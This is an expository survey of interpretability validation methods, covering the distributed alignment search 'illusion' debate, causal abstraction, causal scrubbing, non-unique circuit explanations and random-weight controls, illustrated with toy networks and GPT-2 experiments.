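A component often carries several pieces of information. For example, patching a whole S-Inhibition head in the IOI circuit replaces information about both the repeated name, which the model should avoid, and its position. To study the position alone, we want to patch only the direction that encodes it. A single direction might well be enough, because the repeated name has only two possible positions, first or second.

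Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be a component's activations on inputs A and B, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. The activations have the values $p_A = v \cdot h_A$ and $p_B = v \cdot h_B$ along it. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

The result has A's value along $v$ and keeps B's values along all directions perpendicular to $v$.

Finding $v$ is the hard part. One can patch the 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small one by one, but not the layer's infinitely many directions.

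### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the direction by optimisation. The researcher starts with a simple hypothesis about the computation, such as "work out whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name". The hypothesis predicts what the model would output if an intermediate result, such as the position of the repeated name, were different.

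Suppose input B is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and input A is the same text with the first two names swapped. In A, the name to avoid, "John", comes first. If we copy only the position of that name from A into B, the model should avoid the first name in B, "Mary", and answer "John".

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe the general procedure. An invertible matrix turns the activation into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to encode the intermediate result. DAS replaces those numbers with the ones from another input, converts the list back into an activation $\hat{h}$, and runs the rest of the model. It then adjusts the matrix, but not the model, to minimise

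$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\big(c_k \mid x_k, \hat{h}_k\big)$$

where $c_k$ is the output that the hypothesis predicts for the $k$-th pair of inputs and $x_k$ is the input that receives the patch. If the matrix is a rotation and DAS replaces only one number, this amounts to choosing $v$ in the patching formula. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted output.

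The loss depends only on the model's output, so any direction that produces the right answer when patched gets a good score, no matter which parts of the model carry its effect.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

A patch along $v$ can work only if the two inputs have different values along $v$ (otherwise $p_A - p_B$ is zero) and changing the value along $v$ can change the output. A direction that the model uses to pass on the information has both properties, but Makelov and colleagues point out that $v$ can also get them from two unrelated directions.

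One of these is a disconnected direction. Its value varies with the input, but nothing later in the model responds to it. The other is a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has nearly the same value on all the inputs under study. Patching along either one alone does almost nothing. Now mix them in equal parts:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

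The disconnected part makes $p_A$ and $p_B$ different, and the patch adds that difference along the whole of $v$, including the dormant part. The later layers therefore receive a change of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(v_{\text{disconnected}} \cdot (h_A - h_B)\big)\, v_{\text{dormant}}$$

which would not occur on any ordinary input. Equal parts give the largest effect. If the mix is at an angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected direction, the factor of ½ becomes $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha$, which is greatest at 45 degrees.

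### A network with three neurons

The smallest example is a network that copies a number. It multiplies its input $x$ by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get the values of three neurons, then adds them up using the weights (0, 2, 1). An input of 2 gives neuron values of (2, 0, 2) and an output of 0 × 2 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2.

Neuron 1 is disconnected because its output weight is 0. Neuron 2 has an output weight of 2 but is dormant because its value is always 0. Neuron 3 appears to carry the number from input to output.

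Suppose we patch from an input of 6, which gives (6, 0, 6), into an input of 2. The two inputs have the values $6/\sqrt{2}$ and $2/\sqrt{2}$ along the mixed direction $v = (1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$.

| Patch along | Neuron values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| neuron 1 | (6, 0, 2) | 2 |
| neuron 2 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| neuron 3 | (2, 0, 6) | 6 |
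| the mixed direction | (4, 2, 2) | 6 |

Patching the mixed direction works as well as patching neuron 3 if we look only at the output. But it leaves neuron 3 at 2 and works by giving neuron 2 a value that no input can produce.

### A direction in an unused layer

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They ran DAS on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP at the final word. This MLP comes after the S-Inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and before the Name Movers, which receive it. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP contributes little to the task. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the residual stream just after layer 8. They trained each direction on several hundred pairs of sentences and tested it on sentences with new names, places and objects and a new template.

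Each patch was meant to make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured its success by the fractional decrease in the logit difference:

$$1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}$$

A score of 0 percent means the patch changed nothing, and 100 percent means it made the right and wrong names equally likely. Above 100 percent, the wrong name is more likely, and below 0 percent, the patch increased the right name's advantage. Interchange accuracy here is the share of sentences on which the patch made the model choose the wrong name.

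| Patch | Decrease in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part alone | 127.5% | 63.1% |
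| Its disconnected part alone | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Replacing one direction in the MLP layer removes almost half of the logit difference, even though replacing the whole layer slightly helps the model choose the right name. The average logit difference on the test sentences was about 3.3 before patching. A 46.7 percent decrease would lower it to about 1.8, reducing the odds on the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

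The rows for connected and disconnected parts come from a diagnostic test. The MLP layer converts its 3,072 neuron values into the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. This conversion discards at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' space, so a change within them can't affect anything later. Any direction in the layer therefore splits exactly into a disconnected part that lies in these dimensions and a connected part orthogonal to them. If the model uses a direction to pass on the position, patching the connected part alone should work about as well as patching the whole direction. For the MLP direction, the effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 percent.

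Other measurements fit the theory. The two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the predicted equal mix. The disconnected part distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part did. The patch also made the layer write a strong position signal into the residual stream, where it normally writes only a weak one.

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, 127.5 of 140.7 percent. The test is less exact here because later components together respond to every direction in the stream, so Makelov and colleagues counted only the 192 dimensions that feed the Name Movers' queries as connected. The rest of the direction still had an effect of 13.9 percent, so it was not truly disconnected. Independent evidence also supports this direction. The S-Inhibition heads write to it, and it has a similarity of 0.78 to the direction that most strongly shifts the Name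 Movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

### Random weights work too

To check whether Wang and colleagues had missed a role that the layer 8 MLP plays in the task, Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on a version of the layer with random weights, scaled so its outputs were a normal size. They kept the real layer's output, so the model still worked, and added only the difference that the patch made in the random layer. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than the one in the trained layer.

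This is the causal counterpart of the random directions in the BERT study. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a successful patch there can't be evidence of what training put into the layer. The result depends on where the layer is in the network.

Makelov and colleagues also suggest that such directions are common. Suppose an early component sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream, with an MLP layer between them. The layer reads from the stream, so its neuron values will usually vary with the signal, and this provides the disconnected part of the direction. The layer can also write in any direction of the stream, including the one the later component responds to, and this provides the dormant part. The layer doesn't need any role in the task for either to exist. Measurements on real models support each step, but the paper demonstrates the complete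 effect only for IOI and factual recall. Patching more directions at once does not avoid the illusion. When 100 dimensions were patched in the MLP layer instead of one, the decrease grew to 62 percent.

### Editing facts in a model

The experiments on facts used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). For pairs of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, DAS found directions in many MLP layers that, when patched, made the model give the other fact's answer. As with IOI, the effect disappeared when the researchers patched the whole layer or only the direction's connected part.

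These patches resemble ROME, a method for permanently rewriting facts in a model that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME changes an MLP layer's output matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^\top$. When the layer's neurons have the values $x$, the edited layer adds an extra $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the residual stream. Similarly, a patch along $v$ adds a multiple of $Wv$, determined by the difference along $v$ between the neuron values for two inputs.

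Makelov and colleagues prove that for every such patch there is an edit of this kind with the same effect on the layer's output at the patched word. Conversely, they found that a slightly more general intervention along one direction closely approximates ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. This intervention relies almost entirely on the disconnected part. When they removed that part, the score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that the model gives the new answer a probability of 1.

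In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that ROME can rewrite a fact even in layers where patching gives no evidence that the model stores it. Dormant directions may explain this result, because an edit that works through one could succeed even if the layer didn't store the fact. The edit really does change the model, as intended, but its success doesn't show that the fact was in that layer.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

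Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They use the three-neuron network to argue that explanations everyone accepts would also count as illusions under the diagnostic.

The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so a change along (0, −1, 2) has no effect: 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. Neuron 3 lies partly along this disconnected direction, and splits into

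$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

where the last term is the connected part. Patching from 6 into 2 along neuron 3 gives 6. With the connected part alone, the output is only 2.8, so 20 percent of the effect remains. The MLP direction in GPT-2 kept 29 percent (13.5 of 46.7). By this test, the "correct" neuron is more illusory than the direction that was supposed to be an illusion.

The 20 percent figure comes from using the connected part at its length of 0.45, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the discrepancy larger, but in this network the rescaled patch gives 6, the full effect. The diagnostic still fails to single out the mixed direction, which also gives 6 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as neuron 3. The reply's conclusion about the toy network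 therefore holds, even though its example is sensitive to scaling.

Activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and nothing prevents those directions from overlapping with ones that later layers ignore. So a direction that the model uses will usually have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the layer 8 MLP are probably common, but regard this as a fact about the geometry of activations that methods such as DAS should be able to discover. The IOI results don't show how much of its effect a faithful direction in an MLP layer would lose, because they include no MLP layer known to matter for the task.

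In their reply, Wu and colleagues also argue that the experimental evidence is weak. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time, although GPT-2 does the unpatched task with 91.6 percent accuracy. In their own work, they often see interchange accuracies of around 85 percent, and they would read 4 percent as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the probabilities barely change. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 percent.

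That example is correct, but it doesn't describe the IOI experiment, in which the model started with a strong preference. One would also expect low interchange accuracy from patching only one of several contributors. Four heads send the position signal, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects as large as the MLP direction's would be enough to reverse the answer. The 46.7 percent is therefore a real effect, but someone who scored DAS by interchange accuracy, as is usual, would not have mistaken this direction for a discovery.

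The objection to the fact experiments is stronger because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. DAS only had to find a direction that returns the other answer. Many directions can do this, and nothing suggests that the ones it found would work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse such a design. The objection doesn't apply to IOI, where the test sentences were new.

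Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got similar results, with interchange accuracies of 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP neurons. The position information enters the stream mainly through layer 8's attention heads. Leaving out heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-Inhibition heads, reduced the accuracy most. The two groups therefore agree that the layer 8 MLP is not where the model handles the position, but they disagree about whether a patch that works there shows a flaw in the method or only a poor use of it.

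### Rotating the network

The deeper disagreement is over what makes neuron 3 the correct answer in the first place. In an appendix, Makelov and colleagues concede that nothing in the toy network does. Its three neurons are one way to describe a three-dimensional space, and one can describe the same space with three other perpendicular directions:

| Direction | Value on input $x$ | Output weight | Role |
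|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $x/\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | carries the number |
| $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$ | $-3x/\sqrt{6}$ | 0 | disconnected |
| $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ | 0 | $\sqrt{3}$ | dormant |

The output is still $x$, but now the mixed direction carries the number, and neuron 3 is a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. Wu and colleagues make the same point with a different rotation. In their view, two explanations of the network are both right, because $x - x + x$ can be read as copying $x$ in two ways.

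In GPT-2, the choice is less arbitrary, because a rotation that swapped the roles would have to mix MLP neurons with attention head outputs. Makelov and colleagues assume that the boundaries between components are meaningful, and they cite evidence that heads and MLP layers perform different functions. Someone who rejects that assumption has much less reason to call the MLP direction illusory.

The results could also mean that the MLP layer contains two position signals, which might cancel when we patch the whole layer. The toy network allows a similar reading. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises its output by 4, and patching along $(-1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 4. Patching along both directions at once has no effect, so we could say either that neurons 1 and 2 play no part or that they contain two strong signals that cancel.

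Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, and they note that some components, such as the Negative Name Movers, do work against others. They still find it unlikely, because the signals would have to cancel almost exactly in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. The best evidence for their view is the experiment with random weights, which produced the same kind of direction in a layer that could not have learned to balance two signals.

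### Where the dispute has gone since

The two sides are now closer to agreement. The version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that appeared at ICLR 2024 lists Geiger, a co-author of the reply, as a fourth author. It attributes the illusion to "naïve approaches" to patching directions and says the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Both versions recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch, and checking how a direction works as well as what it does to the output. Some later methods follow this advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches in the residual stream and chooses subspaces that are as statistically independent of one another as possible, rather than for their effect.

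Grant and colleagues, who include Christopher Potts, another co-author of the reply, treat dormant directions as part of a wider problem. They show that several common interventions, including DAS, produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. They call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. Whether it does harm also depends on the researcher's claim. As a partial remedy, they add a term to the DAS loss that penalises unnatural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departures without lowering accuracy.

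However, naturalness alone would not distinguish the mixed patch from patching neuron 3 in the toy case. The network only produces neuron values of the form ($x$, 0, $x$), and both patches break this pattern. The mixed patch gives (4, 2, 2), and patching neuron 3 gives (2, 0, 6).

The most recent contribution replaces the question of whether an effect is an illusion with one that researchers can measure. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of a learned direction with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. If $w$ is the list of output weights and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two activations, patching along a direction $d$ changes the output by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$, and patching everything changes it by $w \cdot \Delta$. This is exact for the toy network and an approximation for real models. The largest change that any one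 direction can produce is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big)$$

With $w$ = (0, 2, 1) and $\Delta$ = (4, 0, 4), patching the whole activation raises the output by 4, from 2 to 6. Patching only the single direction with the largest effect raises it by 8.3, to 10.3. This is about twice the effect of patching everything, because patching the remaining directions lowers the output by 4.3. A search for the largest effect would therefore select this direction over both neuron 3 and the mixed direction.

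The usual DAS loss rewards larger effects until the model is nearly certain of the answer. In experiments on fourteen language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching directions trained this way just before the output had a larger effect than patching the whole activation on almost all tasks. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, so that it rewarded matching the whole activation's effect. They also examined 4,630 places inside six smaller models where patching the whole activation had no clear positive effect. DAS found a direction with a significant effect at about 4,300 of them, although most of these effects were small.

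They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation beside that of patching any learned direction. If patching the direction has an effect but patching the whole activation does not, the direction's effect should not count as evidence that the model uses that location. In the layer 8 MLP, patching the direction had an effect of 46.7 percent and patching the whole activation had an effect of −8 percent, so by this rule the result is no evidence that the layer handles the position.

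Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole activation measures the size of the effect, not how it arises. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7 percent against 123.6, while the mixed direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole. Patching a whole layer also can't distinguish a layer with no signal from one with two signals that cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore leave open whether an effect that the whole activation doesn't produce is an illusion or what Wu and colleagues call "evidence of latent causal structure".

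## Whether a passing explanation is the only one

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality test which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, but not whether researchers have correctly described what those parts compute. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the IOI circuit, the scores depended only on which 26 heads they kept, so swapping the descriptions of the Induction Heads and the Name Movers would not have changed any score. Their evidence for the descriptions came from separate experiments, such as the patches that made the model choose the other name.

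Two general methods, causal abstraction and causal scrubbing, test the description itself. Both require researchers to write the description as an algorithm with definite intermediate results and to say which part of the network holds each result.

### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing an intermediate result in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, $x + y + z$. One hypothesis is that the network computes $x + y$, stores the result somewhere, and then adds $z$.

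To test this, researchers pick a place in the network that might hold $x + y$. They patch the activation there from one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), which is called an interchange intervention, and compare the output with the one that the hypothesis predicts. In Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the base is [1, 3, 5] and the source is [4, 5, 6]. Replacing the base's partial sum of 4 with the source's 9 should change the output from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. Other contents would give other outputs:

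| What the chosen place holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| $y + z$ | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| $x$ alone | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

Two of the alternatives give 12, so one pair of inputs can't separate every hypothesis. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange accuracy, whose full name is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

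$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{s \to b} = A_{s \to b}\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $N_{s \to b}$ is the network's output on base $b$ after the swap from source $s$, and $A_{s \to b}$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source, so for larger problems researchers test a random sample of pairs.

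Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a harder test than getting the right answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small logic network that is correct on all four possible inputs. The algorithm proposed to explain it has two intermediate variables, each tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The network fails six of these 32 tests, so its IIA is 81.25 percent.

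Swapping activations also improves on probing, which trains a classifier to read a variable from the activations. A probe can find information that the network never uses, whereas a swap has no effect unless later layers depend on the swapped activations. In a study of logical relations between sentences, Geiger and colleagues found that a BERT-based model with 88 percent accuracy partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm, while a simpler model with 46 percent accuracy showed no such structure.

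We can learn very little from a perfect score if the hypothesis is vague. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares several accounts of how GPT-2 small adds three numbers between 1 and 10. The account in which the model sums all three at once has perfect IIA in every layer. But it includes no partial sums, so it doesn't specify whether the model adds two of the numbers first, or which two.

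### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention should change the output in a predicted way. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead makes all the swaps that should leave the behaviour intact if the hypothesis is right, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two checks, and C plays no part. To scrub the model on (5, 6, 7), the procedure works backwards from the output:

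1. It picks another input on which D should have the same value, such as (8, 0, 4), where the answer is also "true".
2. Since 8 is greater than 3, it computes A from some input whose first number is greater than 3. The other two numbers that reach A come from a random input, because A is supposed to ignore them.
3. Since 0 is not greater than 3, it computes B from an input whose second number is 3 or less, again with random values for the rest.
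4. It takes C's activation from a random input.

D then runs on this mixture. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still output "true" as reliably as before. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

The researchers tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. They thought two of its heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. They measured performance on a scale where the intact model scores 100 percent and a model scored against shuffled labels scores 0. A detailed account of the first mechanism preserved 88 percent of the performance, a detailed account of the second preserved 84 percent, and the two together preserved 72 percent. The combined test mixed activations from up to 51 inputs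 in a single run. Redwood Research concluded that the account was subtly wrong in several ways.

The method also exposed gaps in a popular explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. In the simple version, the head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This explanation preserved only 35 percent of a two-layer model's performance. Refinements, such as letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised the figure to 86 percent.

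However, a high score doesn't prove the hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. Like faithfulness scores, scrubbing can also overrate an account that leaves out counteracting parts such as the Negative Name Movers.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that he still considered it the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and the team stopped working on interpretability a few months later. Another commenter replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under the test.

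### Counting the explanations of a small network

Both methods can reject a wrong explanation. To find out whether only one explanation passes, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate. Their paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrows the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data could determine its parameters uniquely.

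Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two inputs (1 if they differ). They first tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and running what was left. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

They then tried to describe each perfect circuit as a set of logic gates. A neuron counts as a gate if some cut-off on its activation separates the gate's 0s from its 1s. One neuron can pass as several gates, as in this made-up case:

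| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Cut-off at 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | OR |
| Cut-off at 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND |

Each choice affects which gates can describe the neurons in the next layer, so the possibilities multiply. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent descriptions each, or about 45,500 across all circuits.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps with an IIA of 100 percent. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. By this test, the network implements both algorithms, and at least one of them in several places.

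The totals overstate the problem in some respects. The 85 circuits had to pass only a faithfulness test, so a circuit with a harmless extra connection counts as a separate one, though a minimality test would reject it. The neuron in the table simply adds its inputs, so "OR" and "AND" are two rough interpretations of the same sum. The tests also ruled out many candidate explanations. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas that a network of its depth could implement, and only four matched.

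Stricter tests would probably not reduce the candidate explanations to one. Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and the authors doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. In the six-part network that Hadad and colleagues analysed, three different circuits pass Wang and colleagues' tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

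The number of explanations also grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit description. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, possibly because a network that has to compute more has less room for alternative explanations.

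### Does the problem persist in larger models?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. To get closer to realistic data, Méloux and colleagues studied a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. But those layers have only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about large networks.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves more generally that a language-model task can have several faithful circuits that share few connections, because there are vastly more circuits than distinguishable outputs. Suppose 20 connections each add between 0 and 1 to the logit difference on one prompt. They form about a million subsets, but every total lies between 0 and 20. If we divide that range into steps of 0.01, each step contains more than 500 subsets on average, so many subsets must have almost the same effect. A circuit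 has to work on many prompts, which is much more demanding, but a real model also has far more than 20 connections. The proof covers only faithfulness, so some of these circuits might fail a test of completeness.

Makou and colleagues conclude from experiments on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that the problem persists beyond toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in trained language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This may be because many different small changes can change the answer when the top options are nearly tied.

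Some alternative explanations are trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that we can always describe the same computation in different coordinates, or add a variable that does nothing. For example, an account in which a neuron stores twice a number and the next layer halves it differs only trivially from one in which the neuron stores the number itself.

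### When any algorithm fits any network

Causal abstraction has a more basic weakness. It needs a map that translates between activations and the algorithm's variables. In distributed alignment search the map is a rotation, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and a network might encode information in a more complicated form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, practically any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

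The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- For every output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The sum of three numbers, $x + y + z$, shows why this works. Because every layer's activation identifies the input, a complicated enough map can compute $x + y = 4$ from it, even if the network never adds $x$ and $y$. We then replace the 4 with 9 and run the map in reverse to get a new activation. If $z = 5$, the map can be built so that this activation makes the later layers output 14. The explanation then gets a perfect score, which is taken as evidence that the network adds $x$ and $y$, even though the map did the addition.

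To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, the researchers used a reversible neural network as the map and IOI as the task. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, whether the repeated name came first or second. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On models with random weights, which can't do the task, the learned maps reached an IIA of 100 percent at every size. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the network gives the right answers.

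They also followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most complex map scored nearly 100 percent from the beginning. A linear map's score stayed much closer to the model's accuracy.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it, and it may not work on new data. On a task about comparing vectors, one of the three algorithms never rose much above 50 percent with any map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map with too little capacity. The IOI maps worked on test sentences outside the training data but failed when those sentences used different names. They had apparently relied on particular names instead of learning a general way to find the position.

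### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps makes a high score more likely to reflect what the network does, because a rotation can't do much computing by itself. However, the test then assumes that networks represent the relevant information linearly, and we can't use it to confirm that assumption. If a network stores a variable in some other form, a linear test may miss it and lead us to reject the right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a more flexible map may find structure that the network doesn't have.

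The seriousness of the first risk depends on how often networks use non-linear representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use them, but it reports no known case of a pretrained language model in which a non-linear representation carried a causal variable. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models. But the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

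Linear maps don't remove the second risk either. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. The misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP was also linear, and the same search succeeded in a layer with random weights.

A compromise is to report scores for maps at several levels of complexity. If a simple map works on the trained network but only a complex one works on an untrained network, the difference is evidence that the trained network learned something. Researchers had the same debate about how powerful a probe should be, and they proposed several such methods but didn't agree on a rule.

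### Explanations of untrained networks

Makelov and colleagues used random weights as a control for a single layer. Other researchers have used the same control for whole networks and for other methods.

The best-known early test of this kind concerned saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared the network's maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that the maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, depended on neither the weights nor the training data.

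The test's results for particular methods were less reliable than the idea behind it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and produced different-looking maps for a random one. A method can therefore fail this kind of test because of the images used.

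Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features like those in Hanna and Mueller's circuits. Researchers often have a language model describe a feature from the examples that activate it most, then score the description automatically. In the paper's main scoring method, a language model is given texts with certain words marked and judges, from the description alone, whether those are the words that activate the feature.

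The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the models with random weights. Descriptions of features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest. As a control, the researchers also gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual input numbers, and the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect meaningless features, but it often can't distinguish learned features from those of an untrained network.

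A different measure, entropy, did separate the trained models from the random ones. The researchers used it to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way, so most of their features responded to only one or a few tokens.

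### What a random network can carry

The features of a random network need not be illusions. Suppose each word's input $x$ is a combination $Dz$ of a few concepts, where $z$ lists how strongly each concept is present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The list $z$ is the same even though the directions have changed. A sparse autoencoder that recovers $z$ from the random network has found real structure that came from the text, not from training. The label "responds to the word 'bank'" could be accurate. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, and their experiments with artificial data suggest that random layers may even make such structure sparser. They conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found learned computations, not that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

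A comparison with random weights therefore tests whether the model learned to compute sentiment, for example, but not whether a direction carries information about sentiment. A direction can carry that information even if a random network has such a direction too.

The choice of control also matters. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts in networks trained to solve equations. It compares each result with those from untrained networks and from networks trained on other equations, and accepts the result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the comparison group. It rejects the simpler control of shuffling a concept's values across positions, because shuffling destroys smoothness. Every smooth concept therefore passed easily, even though random networks also compute many smooth functions.

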